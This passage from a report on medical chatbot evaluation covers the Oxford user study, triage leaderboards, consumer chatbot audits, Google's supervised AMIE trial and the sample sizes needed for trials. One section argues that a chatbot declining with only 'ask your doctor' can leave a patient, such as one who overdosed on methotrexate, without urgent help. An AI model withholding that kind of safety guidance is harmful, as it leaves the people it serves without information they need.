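| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
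| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. The loss was larger at the next step, where at most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a correct final answer.

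Failures often began when participants left out information the model needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the participant never supplied the rest. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

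The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than choosing at random from the suggestions.

Doctors, like patients, lose information when they use a model's answers. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested, and they scored below leading models working alone.

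The Oxford study's participants were not ill, so they may have been less careful than worried patients, and they may have left out details because they were copying from a written scenario. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well ask better questions. The study is still strong evidence that a model's own score doesn't predict how well its users will do. Even where models scored above 80% on matching exam questions, participants using them sometimes scored below 20%. Simulated patients could not replace human participants either. When other language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

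Decoding, steering and stronger medical knowledge do little for this failure, because the models could already answer correctly. Search didn't solve it either, since Command R+ could search the internet and its users did no better than the others. Remedies have to change the conversation between the model and the patient. A model could ask for missing symptoms before it answers, as a doctor would, then recommend one course of action and check that the user has understood it. Links to sources are a weak safeguard, because many citations don't fully support the claim beside them and patients are less able than doctors to notice.

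### Declining when no clinician is at hand

Abstention relies on someone else answering the question. In the answer-or-decline rule, the penalty for declining can be almost as large as the penalty for a wrong answer when a patient has no doctor to ask.

In a hypothetical case, a woman realises on a Saturday night that she has taken her weekly methotrexate tablets every day for five days. The reply "Please ask your doctor" would contain nothing false, but she may wait until Monday and take two more doses. The model can decline to give the antidote dose and still tell her to stop the tablets and go to an emergency department now.

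For patients, the useful decision is therefore often how urgently they should see a clinician. The *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, run by the company Cortico, scores models on this decision. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for sending a harmless case for urgent care. Under these penalties, sending the patient is the better choice whenever the chance of serious illness is above one in eight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in late 2026, at 73.5, but it was not clearly better than four other models, including GPT-6 Astra. The choice between the leading models therefore matters less here than where the developer sets the threshold for urgent care.

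A low threshold for recommending urgent care creates other problems. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would miss no haemorrhages, but it would fill emergency departments, and people would soon ignore it. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots made people more cautious than the control group. In all four groups, participants tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

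### Audits of consumer chatbots

Tests of the products people use show a mixture of these failures. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patient questions were unsafe. The editorial on AI-generated health advice describes failures in a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama. Some answers left out emergency precautions about miscarriage, some suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history, and one of the unsafe recommendations was to give infants water. Only the advice about water is clearly false. The others are an omission and a conclusion based on too little information, and a fact-checker could easily pass both.

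Ramaswamy and colleagues audited ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, using cases written by clinicians, and found that it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test format contributed to this result. The prompts imposed rules that a patient would not. They required the model to choose a letter from A to D, forbade clarifying questions and told it to use only the information in the message.

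The objection is reasonable, and the reply gives some direct evidence for it from open models. Internal features that represented medical content were active while the models read the case but inactive when they chose a letter. However, the ban on clarifying questions may also have helped the model. The clinicians' cases presumably contained the important symptoms, which were missing from over half of the first messages that Bean and colleagues read closely. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, and the true rate could be lower or higher.

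Companies also update these products often, so an audit can describe a version that patients no longer use. That is a reason to repeat audits after each major update, with conversations in which the chatbot can ask questions.

### A supervised system that worked well

The best result with real patients comes from AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text before an appointment. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE is a general Gemini model with detailed instructions and no extra medical training. It asks about symptoms, tracks what information is still missing, and summarises the case for the patient to correct before it suggests any diagnosis. This addresses the first loss in the Oxford study, because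 the patient no longer has to guess which details matter.

A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but none needed to. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. Other physicians, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference in safety between its treatment plans and those of the patients' own clinicians, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

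The supervisors stepped in with remarks to three patients. They corrected a false statement in only one case, where AMIE had claimed that a past operation was still in the future. They explained to another patient when to seek emergency care and asked the third about symptoms to rule out an emergency.

The reported diagnostic accuracy may be somewhat too high. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on judgement without a confirming test. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion in such a case, AMIE would have been marked right partly because of its own influence. Its accuracy was a little higher in the 52 cases, although they may also have been easier.

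The study is good evidence for supervised interviews before an appointment, but much weaker evidence for use without a clinician. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Patients needed a computer and had to be comfortable in English. Each patient also had an appointment within five days, so there was little time for an omission in AMIE's advice to cause harm. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that patients did better than they would have without AMIE.

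### Evidence that would justify unsupervised use

Whether a chatbot is an improvement depends on what patients would otherwise use. NOHARM compared models with doing nothing, which is a low standard for cases that a doctor had found difficult enough to send to a specialist. The Oxford control group is a more realistic comparison for most people with internet access, and the chatbots did no better. For someone with no reliable information and no clinic within reach, doing nothing may be the right comparison, so a system could be justified in that setting before it is justified in others.

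The most convincing evidence would be a randomised trial in which ordinary people with real symptoms use either the chatbot or their usual sources, with no clinician watching the conversations. It should include emergencies, pregnant patients and people who write poorly or in another language. Researchers would check medical records to see whether patients reached the right care in time, how many went to hospital unnecessarily, and what happened to people the chatbot told to stay at home. Hallucination rates would help explain these outcomes but could not substitute for measuring them.

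Such a trial would have to be large. If none of n conversations leads to serious harm, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, so AMIE's 100 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without harm, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The stricter limit is reasonable for a popular product, because 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week and harm to 1 in 10,000 of them would mean 23,000 people.

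A trial with 30,000 participants would also include enough emergencies for a useful comparison. If 2% of participants had an emergency, each group would have about 300 emergencies. The trial could then detect a fall in missed emergencies from 50% to about 39%, but not a much smaller improvement.

Starting with such a trial would be unethical, so the evidence has to come in stages. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before any public release, beginning with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions as systems succeed. A supervised study like AMIE's could follow, and then a trial in which clinicians review conversations soon afterwards and contact patients who received dangerous advice. Developers would also need a rule for model updates. Brodeur and colleagues had to switch AMIE to a faster model after 50 patients because of delays. A company that replaces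 its model every few months would need to repeat at least the user tests each time.

Millions of people already use chatbots this way without such evidence. Until it exists, unsupervised use is easiest to justify for questions where a wrong or incomplete answer does little harm, such as what a common test measures, and hardest to justify when people rely on the answer to decide whether to seek urgent care.
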